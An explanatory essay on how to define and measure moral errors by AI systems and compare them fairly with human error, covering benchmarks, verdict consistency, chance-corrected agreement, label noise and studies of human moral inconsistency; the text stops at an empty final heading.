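# How Much Moral Error to Accept from AI, Compared with Human Error

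## What counts as a moral error, and how is its rate measured?

A moral error is a verdict or action that fails a stated standard of right and wrong, such as a near-unanimous human answer, a law or a company's written policy. Without such a standard, a disagreement between two people about assisted suicide doesn't show that either is mistaken. People make moral errors, and so do AI systems that give moral advice or make decisions with moral consequences. Engineers, regulators and courts have reason to ask how many errors to tolerate from AI, given how many people make, but they can't answer with a number until they specify what counts as an error.

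*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six language models 1,296 versions of a dilemma in which someone sees a crime and must decide whether to report it. The crimes ranged from minor, such as a shove in a hallway, to critical, such as a beating that left the victim needing hospital care, and the culprit ranged from a stranger to a close relative. The models nearly always answered yes when asked whether reporting was right, but only about half the time when asked whether people actually do report. In a small pilot, four human annotators judged 80 of the cases, and all four agreed on 61% of them.

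Suppose the chatbot tells the user to report the friend, and the user later complains that the answer was wrong. The user could mean several things, each of which needs its own test: that almost anyone would have answered differently, that the chatbot gave the opposite answer the day before to the same story with the names changed, or that the answer broke a rule that binds the chatbot, such as a law, a professional code or its developer's own policy.

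### Clear cases, self-contradiction and broken rules

Nearly all informed people give the same verdict on a clear case, but they split on a contested one, and no accepted standard settles the matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the MoralChoice dataset, which separates the two in roughly this way. Each of its 687 low-ambiguity scenarios has a plainly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. Both options in each of its 680 high-ambiguity scenarios break some rule of common morality, as when a relative wishes for assisted suicide.

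Testing on clear cases can reveal gross failures, which do occur. When the researchers placed an irrelevant, mildly unpleasant anecdote before the low-ambiguity scenarios, the probability of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, picking the better option fell by about 30 percentage points on average. Emotionally neutral anecdotes lowered it by most of that amount, so the extra text seems to matter more than its mood. But a perfect score on clear cases does not show how a system handles cases where people may well differ, such as that of the friend who shoved somebody in a hallway.

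The answer key can also be wrong. For *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), philosophers relabelled samples from ETHICS, a benchmark labelled by crowdworkers. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the pairs in the part that asks which of two scenarios is more pleasant. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes some apparent failures of leading models to human-written scoring guides that left out considerations a reasonable person might raise.

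Researchers can test whether a model's moral verdicts are consistent without knowing which ones are correct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in ways meant to preserve the moral conflict and collected verdicts from four models. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. That is about the rate expected from repetition alone, since 4–13% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%.

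*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) points out that incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Each conflicting pair therefore contains at least one mistake, so the rate of flips gives a lower bound on the error rate without anyone having to decide which verdicts are wrong. If 24.3% of pairs conflict, at least 12% of all the verdicts in the comparison are wrong.

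The lower bound holds only if the changed detail is irrelevant. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that giving different answers to two paraphrases is not a failure if a reader could reasonably interpret them differently. A change of narrator is a borderline case, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that it can alter the social context a model infers. So 12% is probably too high as a lower bound.

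A model can also be consistent without judging well, as a chatbot that condemned everything would be. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose training kept its verdicts stable when researchers reordered the material but barely changed its moral judgment. After training, the model sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. Human verdicts also shift with order and wording, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats whether models shift more as an open question.

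Written rules offer a firmer standard, because anyone can read them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' behaviour guidelines, with each developer's own model as judge. Anthropic's model complied in about 82% of tests, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. Unlike a survey, a rule can settle a contested case for practical purposes. If a hospital's code requires staff to report a colleague, a chatbot advising those staff can be judged against the code, whatever the public thinks.

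The test measures whether a model follows written guidelines, and those guidelines may be poor. One of OpenAI's guidelines told the assistant to respond to dangerous situations with a disclaimer and generic advice. In one test of this guideline, a user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool, an ambulance was on its way and nobody present knew CPR. The models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked them non-compliant, though on any ordinary view of morality the models had done the right thing.

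### Majority votes and moral truth

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, often crowdworkers' labels. Only 28 tested consistency, and 10 tested whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people accept.

A majority label is a legitimate reference standard, but it only records what a group of people answered. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) makes this criticism of the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A model that matches the votes has matched a sociological fact, and counting more votes would not settle whether people *ought* to spare the young before the old.

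Taking a vote also loses information. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had three annotators judge each item, so a majority could be two against one, and the paper warns that such a label can hide the minority's reasons. The rule for combining votes matters too. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) contrast counting a text as moral content when a majority of annotators flag it with counting it when even one does. Earlier studies using majority labels had concluded that models beat people, while studies using the single-flag rule had found that models missed more moral content than expected.

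Majorities can even contradict themselves, a problem Snoswell and colleagues take from social choice theory. Suppose three people consider the friend's case.

| | Was the harm serious? | Does serious harm require a report? | Should the user report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's views are consistent, but majorities hold that the harm was serious, that serious harm requires a report, and that the user should not report. A model built to match the majority on all three questions would therefore contradict itself.

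Votes are still useful, because near-unanimity among people who know the facts is good evidence that a case is clear, and a two-to-one split is evidence that it is contested. The mistake is to treat the majority view in a split as the right answer and count the minority view as an error.

A deeper objection is that there may be no right answers at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. To a realist, a mistaken verdict gets a moral fact wrong, and the tests above are indirect evidence of such mistakes. Among anti-realists, non-cognitivists hold that "reporting him is right" expresses something like an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that if realism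 is false, a benchmark for ethics is impossible because there is no ground truth to measure against.

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument applies to scores presented as measuring how ethical a system is, but not to scores whose standard is stated. Realists and anti-realists can both accept that it is a matter of fact whether nearly all of a group of nurses call an act wrong, whether a model reversed its answer overnight, or whether an answer broke a published rule. The anti-realist can read "error" as a breach of a standard that some person or community has adopted. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to this view, since they want researchers to talk about values and say whose values they mean. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) likewise grants the anti-realist that human votes may be the best available measure of social acceptability, and objects only when researchers present them as facts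 of ethics.

### The rate, and the cases behind it

The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, so twelve failures in 400 cases is a rate of 3%. Nearly all the difficulty in measuring it comes from who chose the cases.

The measured error rate can depend heavily on which requests are tested. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated several hundred thousand requests that force a trade-off between two values, then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published guidelines. The judges flagged at least one of the five models on 23.9% of a random sample of these requests, and on 82.1% of a sample on which the same five models disagreed strongly with one another. Neither figure estimates how often the models go wrong in ordinary use, because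 all the requests were deliberately awkward. LaCroix and Luccioni note that rare situations are hard to represent in data, so a test built from common ones can understate the problem by missing the failures that matter most.

A single rate also mixes two kinds of mistake, condemning an innocent act (a false positive) and missing a real wrong (a false negative). If the friend only borrowed the car, "report him" is a false positive; if he stole it, "leave it alone" is a false negative. The two rates have different denominators, because the false-positive rate is the share of innocent acts condemned and the false-negative rate is the share of wrongs missed.

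Skorski and Landowska measured misses and false alarms in spotting moral content in text, a task that differs from condemning acts but allows the same two kinds of error. They compared answers with a statistical estimate that pooled the annotators' labels and gave more weight to reliable annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while people missed 52.7%. The models raised false alarms on 16.1% of the texts without moral content, compared with 10.1% for people.

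Whether the models or people make fewer errors depends on the share of texts with moral content. At those average rates, if half of 1,000 texts have moral content, the models make about 178 errors and people about 314. If only 100 do, the models make about 164 and people about 144. The ranking flips when the share falls below roughly 15%, although nobody's ability has changed. A comparison of people and machines therefore needs both error rates and the mix of cases the system will handle. It also needs a severity weight, which represents how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

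### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, which is consistent error in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilos heavy, and noisy if its reading changes each time you step on it. You need to know the true weight to measure the scale's bias, but not to measure its noise.

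Moral verdicts show both noise and bias. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found noise when they gave models the same text more than once, and the verdicts differed in 4–13% of cases. They found bias when they added short cues to the stories. Sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" shifted verdicts in one direction, towards blaming the narrator.

Shaw and colleagues show this distinction by reporting two figures for each distractor: the average size of the shift, ignoring direction, and the net shift after increases and decreases cancel out. On short everyday situations, unpleasant anecdotes raised the probability that one small model, Gemma 3 4B, would answer "wrong" by 48 percentage points, nearly all in the same direction. On the longer Reddit stories, the shifts were still large, up to 28 points, but their direction was not consistent across models.

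Noise and bias also need different remedies. Asking a model the same question fifteen times and taking the most common verdict removes much of the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. A chatbot that always tells users to report their friends has no noise, but if that advice is wrong for minor offences, it is wrong every time someone asks about one.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Sorting clear cases from contested ones means measuring inter-rater agreement, or how often different people give the same verdict on the same case. The raw percentage flatters the raters, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

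kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If both answer "wrong" half the time, they would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of cases. If both answer "acceptable" 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases. Here are two such pairs of raters, each judging 100 cases.

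| | Each answers "wrong" half the time | Each answers "acceptable" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "wrong" | 34 | 4 |
| Both say "acceptable" | 34 | 84 |
| They differ | 32 | 12 |
| Observed agreement | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36 | 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33 |

The pair of raters that agrees on 88 cases has the lower kappa. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with identifying this paradox, which appears whenever one verdict dominates. Kappa even drops just below zero when each rater calls 99 of 100 cases "acceptable" and they agree on 98.

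The table suggests that the low kappa reflects real disagreement and is not just a quirk of the formula. In the right-hand column, at least one rater said "wrong" on 16 cases, but both said it on only 4. The raters agree about the innocent acts but hardly at all about the guilty ones, which most people would care about more. Still, with so few "wrong" verdicts, a few changed answers would change kappa a lot, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement and the counts.

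The number of available verdicts also affects kappa. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form model answers into five categories of blame. The raters agreed on 66.1%, slightly less than the left-hand pair above, yet kappa was 0.57, because chance produces far less agreement across five categories than across two. After the researchers merged the categories into "narrator to blame" and "narrator not to blame", agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76.

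A variant called Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. It was 0.53 for the four people who judged whether to report the culprit, which the researchers call moderate, and 0.42 for Zhang and colleagues' three AI judges, who had the full text of OpenAI's guidelines. Kappa measures only agreement, so raters who share a prejudice can score a perfect 1. But a low kappa among the judges casts doubt on any error rate based on their judgments. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models broke the guidelines in 9.7% of cases if a majority of the judges had to find a violation, and in 49.4% if one judge was enough.

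## How often do people disagree with one another and with themselves?

Claiming that an AI errs more or less often than people requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specific group of people on the same cases under the same conditions. Much of the research so far has measured how far people differ in their moral verdicts, and how often one person gives the same verdict on the same case at two times (test-retest stability).

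### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five others. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again. The researchers changed the characters' names in between to make the stories harder to recognise.

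On average, 49% of the ratings changed. About 14% reversed, crossing from one side of the scale to the other, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. The other changes were only in degree. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than a small shift around the midpoint. Reversals were least common on a dilemma called Transplant (8%) and most common on one called Gas (20%). Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, but only about 5% reversed more than two, so a few careless people can't account for the result.

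The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first rating did not help predict the second. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had found the same correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas, given at least eight days apart. They took it as evidence that moral judgment is strongly consistent.

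Both readings can be right, because a correlation and a reversal rate measure different things. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average answer across the dilemmas with their average a week later, which shows whether the people most willing to sacrifice one for five were still the most willing. The correlation can stay high while individual verdicts flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A high correlation is therefore more reassuring to a psychologist measuring whether someone leans towards utilitarianism (the view that the best act is the one with the best overall consequences) than to a patient whose case comes up once.

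Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared trolley-style dilemmas with other moral questionnaires from earlier studies and found no sign that the dilemmas were unusually hard to answer consistently. Test-retest correlations in the earlier studies ranged from 0.44, for an interview about moral reasoning, to 0.82, for agreement with general statements about purity. However, those studies used different scales and different delays between tests.

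Someone who changes a verdict may have reached a better view by thinking about the case during the week or arguing about it with a friend. To test this, the researchers invited everyone back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 people. If reasoning had caused the changes, they should have lasted, and more reflective people should have made more of them. But people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again before the third. Tests of open-mindedness and reflection hardly predicted who would change. About 16% of participants said that thinking or discussion had changed their mind about at least one dilemma, and these people accounted for under a fifth of the reversals.

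The paper concludes that the changes did not generally persist, but the odds don't support so strong a claim. Just 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint in the last interval, so a fivefold increase in the odds means that only about a third of the people who had crossed over crossed back. The self-reports are better evidence that reasons played a small part, though the researchers acknowledge that people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds.

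They also raise the possibility of measurement error. People paid a dollar to answer an online survey may click carelessly, even though their convictions stay the same from week to week. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, 135 people over the first two rounds, which removes the most careless respondents but perhaps not every careless answer. If careless clicking is the explanation, the 14% overstates how often people change their minds when something is at stake. It is still a fair estimate of how unreliable a single survey answer is, and AI is often tested against single survey answers.

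### Who should get the kidney?

Kidney allocation is closer to the decisions that institutions have to make. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions or the order of their details shuffled to disguise the repetition.

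In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs of patients to be clear choices. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while patient B was morbidly obese, would gain 10 years and would be unable to work. In the contested pairs, each patient had some advantages over the other. For example, one would gain 10 more years of life, but the other had waited longer and had an elderly dependant.

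| Kidney pair | Share of all answers that favoured the more popular patient | Average share of a person's answers that matched that person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Clear 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Clear 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Contested 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Contested 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Contested 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the pairs where people agreed with one another, each person also almost always made the same choice each time. On the contested pairs, people went against their own usual choice 12–14% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

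The 14% here and the 14% for the sacrificial dilemmas measure different things. The dilemma figure compares two answers with each other, while the kidney figure compares each answer with the person's most frequent one. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has departed from the usual choice 20% of the time, but two of the ten answers drawn at random would conflict 36% of the time. If the kidney figure is converted this way, using the averages and the spread across participants, two answers by the same person to a contested pair would conflict about a fifth of the time, somewhat more often than in the dilemmas. However, the dilemmas let people avoid choosing by answering "neither", and the kidney survey did not.

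Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. After each choice in the larger study, a window asked participants to confirm which patient would get the kidney, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one contested pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. The researchers estimated from each participant's answers how much weight that person gave to each feature, and people were less consistent when those weights put the two patients nearly level. Some of them may have been indifferent, and so could alternate between the patients without contradicting themselves.

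In a second analysis, Boerstler and colleagues trained statistical models to imitate each participant, then checked how often the models chose the same patient. Two models of the same person, built from different sessions, agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. By this measure, people are only about six percentage points more consistent with themselves than with other participants.

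The true gap is probably wider. The models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person learned from only one session each, which made them noisier. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed a fixed rule, models built from separate sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. By this measure, real people were about nine points below perfect consistency.

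Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions each. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. These figures may be low, because 1,410 people started the study and most dropped out or failed attention checks, so those who remained were probably more diligent than average.

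People in the larger sample also changed in different ways, and nearly half came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, or they may have been settling on a view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish the two. Interviews can help a little. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), four participants changed their minds about whether some feature of a patient mattered while they were reasoning about it. Two did so when an interviewer asked why they thought a patient's dependants were important. So reasons do sometimes change verdicts within minutes, though they explained few of the changes in the week-long study of dilemmas.

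### Three readers, a hundred dilemmas

Kidney pairs describe people only with numbers, so *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) is a useful comparison because it used short stories, adapted from 100 everyday dilemmas in an existing collection. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is a close friend bullying students and must decide whether to report him. Three annotators chose between two actions for every story, first from the story alone and then after reading a bad consequence of each action.

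Any two of the three annotators chose the same action in 65–68% of the 100 stories before reading the consequences (kappa 0.32) and in 66–69% afterwards (kappa 0.36). With only two options, every split vote means that two of the three pairs disagree. The pairwise figures therefore imply that all three annotators agreed on 49 stories before reading the consequences and on 52 afterwards, compared with about 25 if each had chosen by coin toss.

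The annotators also marked which action was better for the person in the story, whether or not it was right. For this question kappa was 0.92, and all three agreed on 94 stories. In the bullying case, for example, silence is plainly better for the bully. So the annotators understood the stories in much the same way but disagreed about what to do. Learning what would go wrong under each option added only three unanimous verdicts.

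Three annotators are too few to represent a population, and the collection consists of dilemmas, so it leaves out the many moral decisions that nobody finds difficult. The 49% figure measures how often three people agree on cases that someone already found difficult.

### Committees, consultants and judges

Professionals who decide ethical questions together, with training and written guidance, might agree more often. The best evidence comes from research ethics committees, which must approve a study before it can recruit human participants. In 2017 England's Health Research Authority oversaw 67 committees, each with up to 18 expert and lay members. The Authority sometimes sends the same application to many committees and compares the results. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two such exercises.

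The committees in those exercises knew they were part of a comparison, and they couldn't question the applicants. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) came closer to normal conditions in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*. They submitted one protocol to 12 committees whose members did not know that others had it, and answered each committee's queries. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies around the time of a blood transfusion.

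| Application | Committees | Opinions | Chance that two committees picked at random gave the same opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| A sleeping box for newborns who share their parents' bed | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
| Feeding premature babies around a transfusion | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

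A provisional opinion means the committee wants changes before it decides, so the first two splits are milder disagreements than a split between approval and rejection. Some of the committees that gave unfavourable opinions might have been less negative if they had been able to talk to the researchers.

In the transfusion trial, dialogue did resolve some disagreements, though it worked better for wording than for principle. Ten committees objected to a passage suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it, and most accepted a new wording. Nine raised concerns about opt-out consent, under which the trial would enroll every eligible baby unless the parents objected. After the correspondence, three still rejected the application because they thought such consent was invalid.

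The committees' reasons varied more than their conclusions. Across the 15 reviews of the herbal medicine trial, Trace and Kolstoe counted 130 separate issues, only 8 of which came up in more than half of the reviews. On average, those eight made up 23% of the issues a committee raised. The minutes did not show why similar discussions sometimes ended in different opinions. Committee members may also be unsure what they are supposed to assess, as they were in an American study of animal research committees covered by *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*.

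One of the English disagreements was about the law. Committees differed over what counts as "storage" under the UK's Human Tissue Act, and so over how the Act applied to the samples in the herbal medicine trial. If the Act has one correct reading, some committees got it wrong, which makes this a rare case where disagreement shows errors against a stated standard.

There is much less evidence about clinical ethics consultants, who advise hospital staff and families on hard cases. *Clinical Ethics Consultation* compared how two American and two Japanese experts analysed the same case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease. All four worked by building consensus among the people involved, but the recommendations differed between the two countries, though four people are too few to estimate a rate of disagreement. Turner, Brummett and Salter found in *On what grounds?* that consultants and teachers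 of ethics consultation rely on widely different references, even on the same topic. They leave open whether people who cite different works also give different advice.

*Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes a 1981 study of criminal sentencing in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges agreed unanimously to impose a prison term in only three. A single dissenter is enough to break unanimity, but the lengths of the sentences also varied widely. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

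It's hard to tell from these studies whether training or deliberation reduces disagreement, because none of them gave the same file to untrained people working alone. The English committees had both, along with a common template with ten headings for their reviews. A pair of committees was still no more likely to agree on an application than a pair of annotators was on an everyday dilemma, but the comparison is weak because it sets three applications, at least one of them contentious, against 100 stories. Expertise in moral philosophy doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point to studies in which several morally irrelevant influences swayed philosophers as well as lay people.

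### From disagreement to error

None of these percentages is a rate of moral error, because only the dispute over the Human Tissue Act had a standard to check the verdicts against. But when people judge the same case more than once, counting their changed verdicts gives us a minimum for their error rate, as it does for models.

Suppose a case has exactly one correct answer under some standard, and a person sometimes answers "A" and sometimes "B". Only one of these answers can be correct, so the person was wrong at least as many times as they gave the less frequent answer.

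On that assumption, whenever someone reversed a verdict, one of their two answers was wrong. People reversed 14% of their verdicts in the sacrificial dilemmas, so at least 7% of all verdicts there were wrong. The minimum is 12–14% for the contested kidney pairs and 1% or less for the clear ones. It is higher for the contested pairs than for the dilemmas partly because people answered each pair more times, which reveals more of their inconsistency. Someone who decided every case by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time, but the minimum calculated from two answers per case would be only 25%.

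The assumption fails, for example, when two patients have an equal claim to the kidney. The standard then doesn't give one answer, so choosing one patient one time and the other the next is not a mistake. But inferring a mistake from a changed verdict doesn't require everyone to share a standard. Even someone who thinks the right answer depends on each person's own values must admit a mistake when a person's verdict changes without a change in their values.

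Inferring error from disagreement between people requires a stronger assumption. In the most evenly divided kidney pair, participants chose the less popular patient in 47.1% of answers. We can infer that at least 47.1% of the answers were wrong only if the same standard applies to everyone who took part.

These figures are minimums, so the actual amount of error could be higher. About 46% of the participants in the dilemma study never reversed a verdict between the first two rounds. Their minimum is zero errors, but they could have been wrong about all six dilemmas both times.

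## How can human and model error be compared fairly?

Suppose 70% of people say an act is wrong and 30% say it is acceptable. A person picked at random matches the majority 70% of the time. Two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time, because both say "wrong" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both say "acceptable" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A model that always says the act is wrong matches the majority every time.

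The model's 100% is higher than either human figure because the scoring counts every minority answer as a mistake. The model need not understand the case any better than people do, so its higher score does not establish that it is better at moral judgment. Taken as an estimate of what people think, its answers are off by 30 points, since they put the share who say "wrong" at 100% rather than 70%.

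The same advantage can decide the result of a whole test. Imagine 600 clear cases and 400 contested ones that split 70/30, with these numbers of answers matching the majority:

| | Typical person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 600 clear cases | 588 (98%) | 570 (95%) |
| 400 contested cases | 280 (70%) | 360 (90%) |
| All 1,000 cases | 868 (86.8%) | 930 (93.0%) |

The model scores higher overall, although it gets 30 clear cases wrong and the person gets only 12 wrong. Its lead comes entirely from contested cases, where disagreeing with the majority isn't an error.

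*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in real data. Five annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over all items, chance-corrected agreement was 0.70 among the annotators and 0.72 between their majority answer and that of Claude 3 Sonnet, an early 2024 model. On the 58% of items where all five annotators agreed, agreement was 1.00 among the annotators and 0.83 between their answer and the model's. The perfect human score is also an artefact, because the researchers selected these items for unanimity. Still, the model's answer differed from the annotators' unanimous answer on 11% of them.

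Even random answers can look good on contested items. Elangovan and colleagues point out that when two people disagree on an item, a label chosen at random can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

### Dropping the contested cases

One response is to remove contested cases before scoring. The ETHICS benchmark, for example, excludes examples on which its annotators disagreed. In the invented test above, this filtering would reverse the ranking and show that people make fewer errors than the model.

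Removing ambiguous examples from a test can also make a model look better than it is. According to Skorski and Landowska, one of the earlier studies in which models beat people at spotting moral content had kept only the less ambiguous examples. Such a test can't show how a model handles contested cases.

It is better to keep all the cases and report results for the clear and contested ones separately, much as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. The human baseline should come from people whose votes were not used to sort the cases. Otherwise the baseline score on the clear cases will be close to perfect, because those cases were classed as clear when the same people agreed on them.

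### Mistakes in the answer key

Even clear cases sometimes carry the wrong label. Suppose a model truly errs on 2% of cases, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent of each other. With two possible verdicts, the model appears to err whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured error = 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.068

Wrong labels in a test can inflate a model's measured error rate. Suppose a model errs on 2% of yes-or-no cases and 5% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. Its measured error rate would be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and even a flawless model would appear to err 5% of the time. Assuming 5% wrong labels is not pessimistic, since philosophers disagreed with 19% of the labels they checked in one part of the ETHICS benchmark.

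Wrong labels also make good and bad judges look more alike. A person with a true error rate of 4%, twice the model's, would have a measured rate of 8.6%, only about a quarter higher than the model's. Researchers who know the label error rate can correct for this by subtracting it from the measured rate and dividing by one minus twice the label error rate. For the model, that gives (0.068 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.02, its true error rate.

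The correction fails if the model and the labellers tend to make the same mistakes, which is plausible when the model has learned from text written by people like the labellers. If all of the model's errors fell on mislabelled cases, its measured error would be 3%, lower than that of a flawless model. If none did, it would be 7%. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no comparison with human labels can detect errors that the model shares with the labellers.

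People have a more direct advantage when they are scored against an answer key they helped to write. *NepPlural* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali comments about migration, notes that its annotators contributed to the final labels, so their scores against those labels are not independent.

### Comparing the model with each held-out person

The remedy is to score each person only against the others. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a benchmark for spotting political inconsistencies, compares one person's answer with the majority of the remaining answers, breaking ties at random.

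Whether a person's own vote counts towards the majority matters a great deal on small panels. Among three annotators drawn at random from the 70/30 population, each matches the panel's majority 79% of the time if their own vote counts towards it, but only 58% of the time if it doesn't. The model that always answers "wrong" scores 78% against all three annotators and 70% against two. Counting a person's own vote makes the person look about level with the model, when a fair comparison puts the person 12 points behind.

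The alternative annotator test turns this idea into a formal decision about whether a model can stand in for human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set out the procedure for at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Set aside one annotator. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as that person, and what share gave the same answer as the model.
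2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus a chosen margin, by more than chance would explain.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

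Counting how many people a model outperforms guards against misleading averages. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.10 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.20 when they are experts, partly because replacing an expert saves more money. This makes sense for a researcher who needs thousands of restaurant reviews labelled, but less sense for moral decisions, where whoever runs the system keeps the savings while other people suffer from the extra errors. The procedure allows stricter margins. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a margin, and they set it to zero when the aim is to show that a model outperforms people.

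Scoring each held-out person against the other annotators still rewards siding with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority answer does at least as well as the held-out person on every item. The two tie when the person sided with the majority, and otherwise more of the other annotators agree with the model. This is acceptable in a test meant to find a cheap source of consensus labels, but passing the test doesn't show that a model makes fewer moral errors.

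Omar and colleagues developed a version for datasets in which different people label different items. They replace one of three human labels on each item with the model's and check whether agreement falls by more than 10% of the disagreement among the humans. One of their 20 datasets, Scruples, contains moral judgments of real-life anecdotes. On a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.38 among people, 0.45 when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied one of the labels, and 0.10 when Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did.

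Omar and colleagues say a rise in agreement suggests that the model may be a better choice than another human annotator. On contested moral questions, agreement may rise only because the model reliably gives the majority's answer. For studies in which the disagreement itself matters, they offer a stricter version of their test that also fails a model for raising agreement too much. The margin for Scruples would be 0.10 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.062, so Gemini would fail because it raised agreement by about 0.07.

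### Comparing distributions of verdicts

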